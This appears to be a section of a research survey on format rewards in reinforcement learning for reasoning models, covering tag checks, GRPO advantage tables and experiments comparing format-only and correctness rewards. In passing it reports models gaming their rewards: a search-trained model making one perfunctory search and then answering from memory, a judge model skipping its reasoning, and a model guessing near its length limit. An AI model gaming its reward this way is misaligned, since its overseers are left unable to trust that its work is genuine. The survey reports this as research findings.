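*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) takes a less cautious approach, still giving accuracy and format one point each, as DeepSeek did. Its format check looks for a keyword before the reasoning and a row of hash marks before the answer. It also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning so that the model can't skip straight to the answer.

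*Structure Over Scale* caps its bonus at 0.75, below the 1 point for a correct answer, so that training favors correctness over layout. The penalties partly undo this. A correct answer with no tags would earn no bonus and lose 0.3 for the missing tags, leaving at most 0.7, while a wrong answer in a perfect layout would earn 0.75.

*Mental-R1* avoids this problem by requiring its answer reward, $\pm\eta$, to be larger in magnitude than its format reward, $\pm\alpha$. A correct answer in the wrong layout scores $\eta - \alpha$, so it ranks above a wrong answer in the right layout, which scores $\alpha - \eta$. *Mental-R1* uses larger values of $\eta$ for rare diagnoses and small datasets, but notes that these values matter only while both layout and correctness vary within a group. Once every response has the right layout, dividing by the standard deviation cancels them.

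### Separating the reasoning from the reply

A visible boundary also lets the model write its reasoning and its reply in different styles. Mistral prompts the model to treat its thinking as scratch paper, where it can be casual and long-winded, and then to write a short, self-contained summary for the user. Mistral found that inviting casual, long reasoning made the model's responses more varied, which helped it explore. This freedom would be harder to allow if the user had to read the reasoning.

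The boundary also helps Mistral keep the model writing in the user's language. Its code checks the language of the problem, the thoughts and the answer separately, and gives a bonus of 0.1 if all three match. Mistral added this because early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

Other supporters say the tags help people inspect the reasoning. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and they consider the layout crucial for readability and for judging the quality of the reasoning. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, a review article, describes a similar benefit for software, since a separate tool can read the think block while users see only the final answer.

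These are real benefits for a company building a product, even if the format reward doesn't improve accuracy. But they require the model to put its reasoning in the think block, and a tag check can't verify that it does. A team could get the same separation by fine-tuning on tagged examples, as DeepSeek did for R1. The reward matters most in zero RL, where the model has no such examples to learn from.

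### Ring-Zero and the stopping point

A model's output ends when it produces a special end-of-text token or reaches the length limit. A base model has had little training in ending an answer, so some supporters want the format reward to teach this. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) gives 0.25 for each correctly placed tag, partly so that the model consistently ends its thinking before it answers. This reward doesn't necessarily teach the model to stop after the answer.

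Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran into exactly this problem. The team, mainly from Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group, applied zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. Its reward, like DeepSeek's, was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, each 0 or 1. To save computing power, the team tested its design choices on a smaller base model with 104 billion parameters, including a comparison of two format rules:

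| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | In a closed think block | In a closed think block |
| Answer | Any text after the block | In a closed answer block |
| Ending | No requirement | End-of-text token after the last tag |
| Result | Responses grew quickly and the reward stayed flat | Responses ended properly |

Tang and colleagues read responses from the model trained under Format A and found endless garbled text after its answers. Format B gives no credit to a response that doesn't end properly. They adopted Format B for every stage of training, including for the trillion-parameter model.

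The likely explanation is that Format A let the model add text without penalty. The garbled text came after the think block, where the format check ignored it. It wouldn't affect the accuracy reward either, as long as the grader could still find the answer. Since every token in a response gets the same advantage, training reinforced the garbled text along with the solution whenever the response scored well.

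The way the algorithm weighted long responses may also have contributed. In the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues added up the updates from all the tokens in a response without dividing by its length, because they wanted the model to write more. In a separate test on the same 104-billion-parameter model, this method made responses longer, while dividing by length kept their length steady. They also found that responses kept growing on easy questions the model already answered correctly. Format A may have allowed growth that the algorithm was already encouraging, and dividing by length might have reduced the problem without a stricter format.

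The comparison is good evidence that a loose format rule can fail badly, but much weaker evidence for having a format reward, because both versions had one. Format B also made three changes at once, adding answer tags, requiring the end-of-text token, and withholding all credit from responses that didn't end properly. The ending requirement seems the most likely reason for the improvement, and it can be enforced without think tags or a bonus. A useful further test would be to drop the format reward and count a correct answer only if the response stops cleanly. Tang and colleagues did not run experiments without the format reward, though other researchers have.

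The result may not carry over to the larger model either. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 89.1% after the first stage, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but there is no version of it trained under another format. Tang and colleagues also report that the smaller model needed a specially designed reward to learn to organize its work into steps and check its answers. The trillion-parameter model did both without one, so it might have needed less help with stopping too.

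The strict rule also seems to have had the side effect that the model sometimes abandoned its reasoning and guessed when it neared what it treated as its length limit. In one example, it had to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. It cited the time it had spent and settled on 20. The correct number is 110, because each of the 11 × 11 pairs of a horizontal and a vertical line forms a triangle with the diagonal, except for the 11 pairs that cross on it. Tang and colleagues attribute such guesses to the reward, because an unfinished response earns nothing, while a guess might be right. The format reward adds to this incentive, since under their formula even a wrong guess earns one of the two available points if it ends properly.

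## The case for rewarding only correct answers

Critics of the format reward agree that code needs a predictable layout to find the answer, but argue that the accuracy reward already teaches the model that layout when the extractor reads only the answer tags. Hu and colleagues built Open-Reasoner-Zero on this principle. This argument implies only that the format reward is redundant. Zeng and colleagues go further and consider rigid format rules harmful.

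### How the accuracy reward enforces the layout

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the extractor can read an answer from response $i$, and 0 if it can't. The accuracy reward is then $e_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ whichever layout it uses. A readable response gets an average reward of $p$ and an unreadable one gets 0, so the readable layout already has an advantage of $p$. A format bonus of weight $w$ raises that advantage to $p + w$.

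On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a format bonus of 0.1 raises the expected reward for using the layout from 0.6 to 0.7, which makes little difference. On a question it gets right 2% of the time, the same bonus raises the expected reward from 0.02 to 0.12. The bonus is therefore close to redundant only on questions the model can already answer fairly often.

The bonus can also reinforce wrong answers. The table shows standard GRPO advantages for a group of four responses when the extractor needs the tags to find the answer.

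| Response | Accuracy only | Advantage | With a bonus of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 1 | +1.73 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Right, no tags | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, with tags | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, no tags | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

Rewarding accuracy alone already favors the tags, because only a tagged response can earn a positive advantage. Adding a format bonus of 1 makes the model more likely to repeat the tagged wrong answer. A bonus of 0.1 would avoid this, because that answer's advantage would be −0.43.

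Some recipes enforce the layout through both the format reward and the accuracy reward. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), which trains a small model to reason about videos, rewards correct formatting and gives no accuracy reward when a format error prevents the code from extracting the answer.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues relied on the prompt to get the model to start using the layout. They used DeepSeek's template and added a reminder before each question to put the answer inside answer tags, with another example. The reminder also says that code will extract the final answer from a box. Altogether, the prompt shows the answer tags four times and the complete pair of think tags twice.

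The accuracy reward is all or nothing. A library called Math-Verify compares the content of the answer tags with the reference answer, and a correct answer earns the full reward even if written in a different mathematical form.

Hu and colleagues were surprised to find that the Qwen2.5 base models often produced well-formed responses before any training. They plotted the share of well-formed responses over the first 100 training steps of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, and they describe the rise as rapid. The labels on the vertical axis run from 40% to 100%, which suggests that neither model started far below 40%. Each step used 64 responses to each of 128 questions, so the 100 steps used about 819,000 responses. They made up less than a tenth of the 32-billion-parameter model's training.

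The larger model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 92.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model, trained from the same base, scored 47.0% and 91.6%, and Hu and colleagues needed a tenth as many training steps. So a model can reach this level without a format reward. But the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because Hu and colleagues also used a different algorithm and different data, and didn't penalize the model for drifting from a reference model.

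They nevertheless call their minimal reward "not only sufficient but optimal", arguing that it leaves no room for reward hacking. They cite preliminary experiments in which complicated rewards were unnecessary and could have allowed hacking. That concern is reasonable for any extra source of points, but the results don't show that the minimal reward is optimal. Even a reward of only 0 or 1 could be hacked if the checker accepted a wrong answer.

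Other projects report different effects from the extra rules. *R1-Searcher* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, credits strict format rewards with making training more stable and preventing reward hacking. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains on varied prompt templates, found that simple format bonuses often gave the best results, while restrictive rules could cause collapse. One such rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the model from adding gibberish, the same problem that Tang and colleagues had. It led to early collapse and much worse performance. These results support Hu and colleagues' preference for simplicity, but not their conclusion that the format reward should be removed.

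*Search-R1* (2025) also trains models to search, and it rewards only the final answer. It leaves out a format reward because the trained model already keeps to the required structure. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, concludes more cautiously from Hu and colleagues' work that format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases.

There is also evidence that layouts are easy to learn. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to alternate between thinking and giving partial answers. Their format reward soon levelled off while accuracy kept improving. This shows that the models learned the layout quickly, but not that they would have learned it without a format reward.

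### InftyThink+ and reasoning in rounds

A layout error does more harm when the model has to get through several rounds before it can answer. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2026) trains models to reason in rounds because one very long chain of reasoning takes a lot of compute and may not fit in the model's context. In each round, the model writes a think block followed by a summary in its own tags. Code extracts the summary, adds it to the original question to make the next prompt, and discards the rest. When the model is ready to answer, it writes a conclusion instead of a summary.

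If the code can't read a summary, it can't build the next prompt, so the attempt ends, usually without a final answer, and earns little or no reward. Yan and colleagues therefore consider a separate format reward largely redundant. They also worry that it would encourage the model to match the template superficially instead of improving its reasoning.

This argument has a small gap. The code stops the loop whenever it finds no summary, which is also how a successful attempt ends, and the grader then checks the last output. A model that had already worked out the answer might therefore break the summary tags and still get the reward. On problems that need several rounds, a broken summary would usually make the attempt fail.

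With a reward for correctness alone, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasoned in rounds improved from 29.5% to 50.9% on the 2024 AIME. The same model reasoning in a single pass improved from 26.7% to 38.8%. Reasoning in rounds can therefore work well without a format reward, but the claim that a format reward would do harm is a design argument rather than an experimental finding.

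The model also didn't have to learn the layout from the reward, because Yan and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on existing reasoning examples rewritten as rounds and summaries. They acknowledge that without this preparation a model typically can't produce well-formed summaries reliably, which makes the reward sparse. InftyThink+ is therefore evidence that a correctness reward can maintain a layout the model has already learned. Open-Reasoner-Zero provides evidence that such a reward can also increase the use of a layout the model already produces fairly often.

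### When no response is both correct and well formed

Neither case covers a model that almost never earns the reward. Suppose a model uses the tags in 40% of its responses and is right in 5% of those, so 2% of all responses earn the reward. The chance of getting at least one rewarded response is 73% in a group of 64, the number Hu and colleagues sampled for each question, but only 15% in a group of eight. Hu and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how often each question could be solved, and removed those with a zero success rate. Their setup was therefore unusually favorable to learning the layout from correct answers.

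Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested answer-only rewards under much less favorable conditions in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by looking up facts in Freebase, a large database of entities and the relations between them. The model first learned to imitate 5,000 examples written by a program, but its answers still matched the reference exactly only about 0.1% of the time. They then rewarded only the final answer, using Search-R1's published settings. After this training, none of the model's 3,531 test responses had a valid format, so it scored 0%, even though 36% of the responses contained the right answer. A second run with different settings also produced no valid responses.

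The result shows that accuracy rewards don't always teach the format, but it doesn't show that a format bonus would have fixed the problem. Sun and Kazakov's next reward added checks on the search commands and on the reasoning before them, and exact-match accuracy rose to 32.5%. But the model had learned to make one perfunctory search per question and then answer from memory. Only one of its correct answers used information from its searches.

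A model can also stop following a format it has learned. In another of their runs, the reward covered the answer, the variety of search commands, and whether the searches returned anything. Accuracy reached 32.2% at step 100. By step 150 the model was putting search tags inside its think blocks, by step 200 the code could no longer parse its searches, and by step 250 accuracy was close to zero. Failed searches presumably earned less reward, as Yan and colleagues' argument requires, but this didn't restore the format. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model kept training stable until at least step 400.

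Changing the algorithm may not help if the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a path-finding puzzle that the base model never solved. All four failed, even though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four worked on an easier version, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

A format bonus does provide a signal in this situation. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, gives 0.3 for the tags, 0.3 for a call that code can parse and 0.4 for one it can convert to a standard form. This is meant to stabilize early training, before fully correct calls become common. Such a bonus can help a model get credit for its right answers, but it can't supply them. If the model can't do the task at all, worked examples are more useful. *S-GRPO* (2026) uses this approach for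 models that handle images, adding supervised signals during reinforcement learning so that training can progress when every response fails.

### Tags that the extractor ignores

An accuracy reward enforces only the parts of the layout that affect the answer check. Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor reads the answer tags, so a response with the right answer inside them gets full reward even if it never closes its think block. Training may still reinforce the think tags, because they often appear in correct responses.

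*Think Twice* (2025) reports a more serious consequence of removing format checks. Without them, a model trained to reason about which of two responses is better learned to skip the reasoning and give only its verdict. The best reward the researchers found was a right-or-wrong score within a required format.

*VideoBrain* (2026) trains a model to choose which frames of a long video to examine. Without format checks, the model made many duplicate or redundant tool calls and could still be rewarded if its answer happened to be correct. VideoBrain therefore gives zero reward to any malformed response without checking the answer.

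A rule like this makes the accuracy reward conditional on correct formatting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends multiplying the format score by the accuracy score instead of adding them. If $f_i$ is 1 only when the whole layout is correct, the reward is $f_i a_i$. This is like Open-Reasoner-Zero's $e_i a_i$, except that the check can include the think tags. The combined reward enforces the tags without rewarding wrong answers, but it also makes rewards rarer at the start of training, because a response has to pass more checks to receive any reward.

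An extra reward can still harm training when it is multiplied by the correctness reward. Yan and colleagues multiplied the correctness reward by a bonus for using fewer rounds, so that only correct attempts could benefit. Training remained stable with a mild bonus, but with two steeper versions the model cut its rounds too quickly and its accuracy fell late in training. A pass-or-fail format gate is less risky because it treats all correct, well-formed responses alike, but a gate that gives partial credit could have a similar problem.

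### Keeping the bonus for readability

Several projects use a format reward because something other than the grader has to read the response. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) requires the model to record a chart's type and its data in separate blocks before answering. The format reward keeps each block readable by code, so a monitor can find and check it. *RAVEN++* (2025), which looks for violations in advertising videos, rewards the layout because later processing and interpretation depend on it. *Saliency-R1* (2025) calls its format reward a "hard interface contract" and gives half of it for exactly one think block and one answer block.

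The argument from the extractor doesn't apply to these projects, because a correct final answer can earn full marks even if the other blocks are unreadable. They could use a gate instead of a bonus, but a gate gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers readable. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) applies its format penalty to both correct and incorrect responses, to encourage well-formed reasoning as well as correct answers.

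This matters for monitoring because people often want to inspect the reasoning when the answer is wrong. A model trained with a gate may still use the layout for wrong answers, because it often can't tell which answers are wrong. But this is less certain on questions much harder than those it learned to answer in training.

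## The view that learning the format explains much of the early gain

Hu and colleagues showed that a model can learn the layout from the accuracy reward. Learning the layout might also explain much of the early gain from that reward. A base model may find the right answer but earn no reward because it puts the answer outside the place the extractor checks, or because it keeps writing until it hits the length limit. Once it learns to stop and put the answer in the expected place, its score rises even if it is no better at mathematics. Researchers can test this by rewarding the format alone and measuring how much accuracy rises.

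### Training on format alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, researchers from the company Baichuan and Tsinghua University trained six models with each of two rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a correct format, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

The format used a LaTeX box, not think or answer tags. The model was prompted to reason step by step and put its final answer in the box, which had to contain valid mathematics to pass the check. A box containing 3/2 passed, while an empty box or one containing "x +* 2" failed. This check comes closer to rewarding a readable final answer than DeepSeek's bonus does. A reward for answer tags should have a similar effect if the extractor reads the answer from those tags, but a reward for think tags alone wouldn't make the answer easier to find.

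The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral's Mathstral-7B, and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid, a Llama model with extra training before reinforcement learning. The main training set, DeepScaleR, had 17,000 mathematics problems. Training used GRPO with eight responses per question and a limit of 3,072 tokens per response, because the Qwen2.5-Math models can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total. The tests were AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American competition) and MATH500, with one response per question.

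For about 15 steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved almost equally under both rewards. The researchers attribute about 85% of the overall improvement to this early phase. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100. This stall is expected because a format reward stops affecting training once every response complies.

The table shows the average score on the three tests. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

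| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format-only reward | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-based 8B | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

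The shares vary partly because the models started with different weaknesses. DeepSeek-Math-7B got 1.0% of MATH500 right before training and 27.4% after format-only training, so it could probably already solve many problems that it failed to answer readably. Mathstral started at 51.4% on the same test. Format-only training added 0.6 points and correctness training added 10.4, which suggests that presentation was not holding it back.

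Chance also affects the Llama-based model's result. Format-only training recovered 83% of the model's gain on MATH500 but a smaller share overall, mainly because of AIME, which has only 30 questions. Correctness training raised the model's AIME score from one right answer to five, while format-only training left it at one. Those four questions account for more than half of the difference between the two rewards in the table.

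The share of the gain that format alone recovers also depends on how good the correctness run was. Liu and colleagues' Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same Qwen base with Dr. GRPO, averaged 60.0 in the same evaluation, while the correctness run averaged 53.0. Format alone recovers 91% of the correctness run's gain but only 64% of Oat-Zero-7B's. The token limit probably lowered the correctness run's score too, because it left little room for longer reasoning. A distilled DeepSeek model of the same size averaged 32.1 with about 3,000 tokens and 63.3 with 8,000.

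Adding a reward for medium-length responses raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score to 56.8, higher than in its correctness run. The Llama-based model and Mathstral still scored slightly lower than in their correctness runs.

### Readable answers and right answers

The researchers also measured format and accuracy separately for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this time sampling responses with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely next token. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that only well-formed responses could count as correct.

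| Training | Well formed | Correct | Correct among well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
| Format-only reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

Format-only training mostly increased the number of readable answers, while correctness training also made the readable answers more accurate. Correctness training taught the format almost as well as the format reward did, which supports Hu and colleagues' argument that a separate format reward is redundant.

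With random sampling, the untrained model got 61.7% right, compared with 50.8% when it always took the most likely token. That 10.9-point difference is half of the 21.8 points that format-only training added in the main test. It probably arises because a model that always takes the most likely token gets stuck repeating itself more easily. The researchers found a lot of repetition at the start of training, including stacks of boxes, and most of it had gone after 15 steps.

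The model can also learn the format without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on its own well-formed responses, right or wrong, gave 71.3% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on reference solutions lowered accuracy to 51.3%, so the model seems to have learned the format better from its own responses.

The researchers argue that the model already had the necessary knowledge. Given 64 attempts at each MATH500 question, the untrained model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly at least once, and correctness training raised this only to 94.4%. But this is weak evidence that formatting was the obstacle. A model that finds the answer once in 64 attempts probably got the other 63 wrong rather than formatting them badly, so training that makes it succeed half the time has improved more than its formatting.

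### Two more format-only experiments

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an even looser check that rewarded any response with a non-empty box. After 300 steps, the model's MATH-500 accuracy had risen by 13.8 points, which is 47% of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

The share was higher earlier in training. At step 150, the format run had gained 22.0 points, or 76% of the correctness run's 28.8. The format run then lost some of its gain. Unlike the surrogate-signals researchers, Shao and colleagues didn't penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy, which may have allowed the decline.

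Random rewards did better than the format reward, raising accuracy by 21.4 points. This makes it doubtful that a gain from a format-only reward always comes from formatting. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python and predicts the output without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

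By step 150 of the format run, 93% of responses contained code. On the 152 questions where the model switched from words to code, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. Those questions accounted for 83 of the 110 additional correct answers. Presumably code responses were more likely to end with a boxed answer, so rewarding boxed answers also rewarded code. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing the word "python", the format reward no longer improved the model. Making the model begin each response by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

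The format reward improved Llama and OLMo models little and made some of them worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for example, used code in 98% of its responses but was less accurate with it than without it. The format reward alone lowered its accuracy, but accuracy rose by 8.9 points when the reward excluded code. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

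In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on 1,209 problems. One problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the final cube root, so it had little mathematics to learn from the problem.

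Wang and colleagues think that fixing the format may explain most of the gain from some of their training problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set. Lyu (2026) summarizes their format-only experiment in *Same Answer, New Box*, reporting that the reward recovered most of the gain. Results from the instruction-tuned version of the same model also support this view. It started at 73.4%, about where training took the base model, and training on one problem added only 1.2 points. But the instruction-tuned model has also had more training in mathematics, so format alone doesn't explain its high starting score.

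### Templates that don't suit the model

The prompt can create the formatting problem that training then fixes. Liu and colleagues tested untrained Qwen2.5-Math models with DeepSeek's R1 template, with Qwen's own template, which asks for a boxed answer, and with the question alone. They averaged the scores over five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B average | 7B average | 7B on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
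| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores zero when the R1 template asks for think and answer tags, though it can solve most of MATH500 without them. The template suits Llama and DeepSeek base models better. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then has to rebuild. A team that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 template could therefore report a large gain, most of which would only reverse the damage done by the prompt.

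The size of the gains in the surrogate-signals results also depends on the baseline. Correctness training took the 7-billion-parameter model from 50.8% to 74.6% on MATH500, and format-only training took it to 72.6%. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the bare question, and measured from that baseline, the gains shrink to 5.6 and 3.6 points. The comparison across papers is reasonable because both used similar token limits and got nearly the same score with Qwen's template. On AMC, however, the correctness-trained model still scores 12 points above the bare-question baseline.

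In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for the same problem, including those by Shao and Wang and their colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those evaluations. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some official scores come from prompts with worked examples. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

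### Strict and lenient scoring

A strict extractor reads the answer only from one place, such as a box. A lenient one also accepts an answer stated in ordinary text. Scoring the same responses with both shows how much of a gain comes from moving the answer:

$$\text{format gain} = g_{\text{strict}} - g_{\text{lenient}}$$

Here $g$ is the accuracy after training minus the accuracy before it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Before training, it gives the right answer to 60 but boxes it for only 35. After training, it gives the right answer to 62 and boxes it for 58. The strict gain, which counts only boxed answers, is 23 points, and the lenient gain, which also counts unboxed ones, is 2. The other 21 points of the strict gain are format gain.

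Lyu used this method on published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. In one example, the base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that recognized only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's more lenient one.

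Across the four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models with a clear gain, the average improvement was 22.5 points with extractors from public code. It was 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor on the same responses, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When language models read the full responses instead, that share was 77%. All four trained models came from Zeng and colleagues' group, but the 82% doesn't apply to their published scores, because their script also extracts answers from the text.

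On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read the last box. Both the base models and the trained ones boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read. Lyu's study and the surrogate-signals study define format differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Lyu's extractor marks a response wrong if it never states an answer, so learning to finish a response counts as a real gain, while the surrogate-signals study counts it as learning the format.

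In one of Lyu's pilot tests, a different prompt left 45% of the base model's responses without a readable answer, and the share of the gain attributed to format fell from over 85% to 31%. Most of the remaining gain came from stating an answer at all. Lenient scoring can't show whether the model had worked out the answer in the responses that lacked one. A researcher could find out by letting those responses run longer or by asking the model for its final answer.

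Lenient extractors make mistakes too. One that accepts the right number anywhere in the text will give credit for an intermediate result. In a pilot test, Lyu's own extractor measured a 19-point loss for a Llama model because training had moved the model's answers to places the extractor didn't check.

The large format share may not hold for bigger models. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with another recipe, Lyu estimated the share at 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, so it had little to learn about the format. With only one such pair of base and trained models, it isn't clear whether the size, the recipe or the base model explains the low estimate.

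### Memorized test questions

Much of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which may have seen the test questions, especially those from *MATH*, during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar.

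*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that format-only and random rewards raise Qwen2.5's scores by making it retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. If so, a format reward should recover much less of the gain on questions the model hasn't seen.

The results on newer questions conflict. The surrogate-signals study tested its 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 and two other sets that the researchers considered uncontaminated. The model's average rose from 5.2 to 16.3 with the correctness reward and to 14.6 with the format reward, so the format reward produced 85% as large a gain. But on AIME 2025, both trained models got only five of the 30 questions right. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per question, which gives a steadier estimate. On AIME 2024, their format reward raised accuracy by 10.3 points and their correctness reward by 15.3. On AIME 2025, the correctness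 reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Gains that come later

Once a model has learned where to put its answer, formatting is a poor explanation for gains that continue long afterwards. In one of Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs, the model was solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. It had probably learned to put its answers in the box long before then, though it could still have been learning to finish its responses on harder questions.

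The surrogate-signals study provides little evidence about such gains because its main comparison covers about 100 steps with short responses, less than a tenth of the training Hu and colleagues gave their largest model. The format explanation is therefore most convincing for short runs on models that initially present their answers badly.

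## Whether removing the format reward changes accuracy

Several teams have tested whether a recipe needs a format reward by training the same model with and without it and comparing the accuracy. In one case the format reward made training collapse, and in another it raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

### A penalty for unboxed answers

The view that format rewards do harm is based largely on an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who trained base models on mathematics problems with GRPO and compared two rewards. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other did the same but gave −1 to any response whose answer was not in a LaTeX box.

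With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer, its accuracy didn't improve, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. In the main runs, which rewarded only correctness, Llama's average over six mathematics tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0 and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2.

This experiment tested a penalty for missing boxes rather than a bonus for think tags. Making the reward negative doesn't matter under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, so adding 1 to every reward to turn −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2 leaves the advantages unchanged. The difference that matters is that a correct answer without a box scores no better than a wrong one without a box. The table shows the advantages for a group with one response of each kind, assuming the grader can read unboxed answers.

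| Response | Correctness only | Added bonus of 1 | Penalty of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, boxed | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
| Right, unboxed | +1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, boxed | −1.00 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, unboxed | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

In this group, an added bonus like DeepSeek's makes the right, unboxed answer neither more nor less likely. The penalty makes that answer less likely and the wrong, boxed answer more likely. This supports Zeng and colleagues' explanation that the rule penalizes many correct attempts by models that can't yet follow the format.

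It doesn't explain Qwen's later decline so well, because Qwen already followed the format. The penalty may have discouraged long reasoning. A response that runs out of space before giving a boxed answer would get 0 under the correctness reward but −1 under the penalty, which is lower than the score for a wrong boxed answer. That would fit the shorter responses, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test it.

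The prompt may also have contributed to Llama's collapse. In the main runs, Qwen-2.5-7B's prompt mentioned a box, but the only instruction in Llama's prompt was to reason step by step. If the comparison used the same prompts, Llama had to learn the box requirement from the penalties alone.

### Models that already write the tags

The closest test of DeepSeek's own bonus comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STVG-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, to find a described event in a video. The model had to say when the event happened and which numbered object was involved. The reward had three parts, each worth up to 1:

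- the overlap between the predicted and true time intervals, divided by the total time they cover
- whether the model picked the right object
- whether the reasoning was in think tags and the prediction in answer tags

Removing the format reward left the training curves nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model could already handle the tags, so the bonus had little effect, as expected under GRPO. But they show only training curves for this comparison, not test scores, so final accuracy could still differ slightly.

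In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. The reward was 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. They also tried adding a format reward and found no significant difference in performance, though they give no figures. They say distillation had already taught the models to follow the format. The format had separate tags for the type of task, the grading criteria, the evaluation and the verdict, so the result isn't limited to simple layouts.

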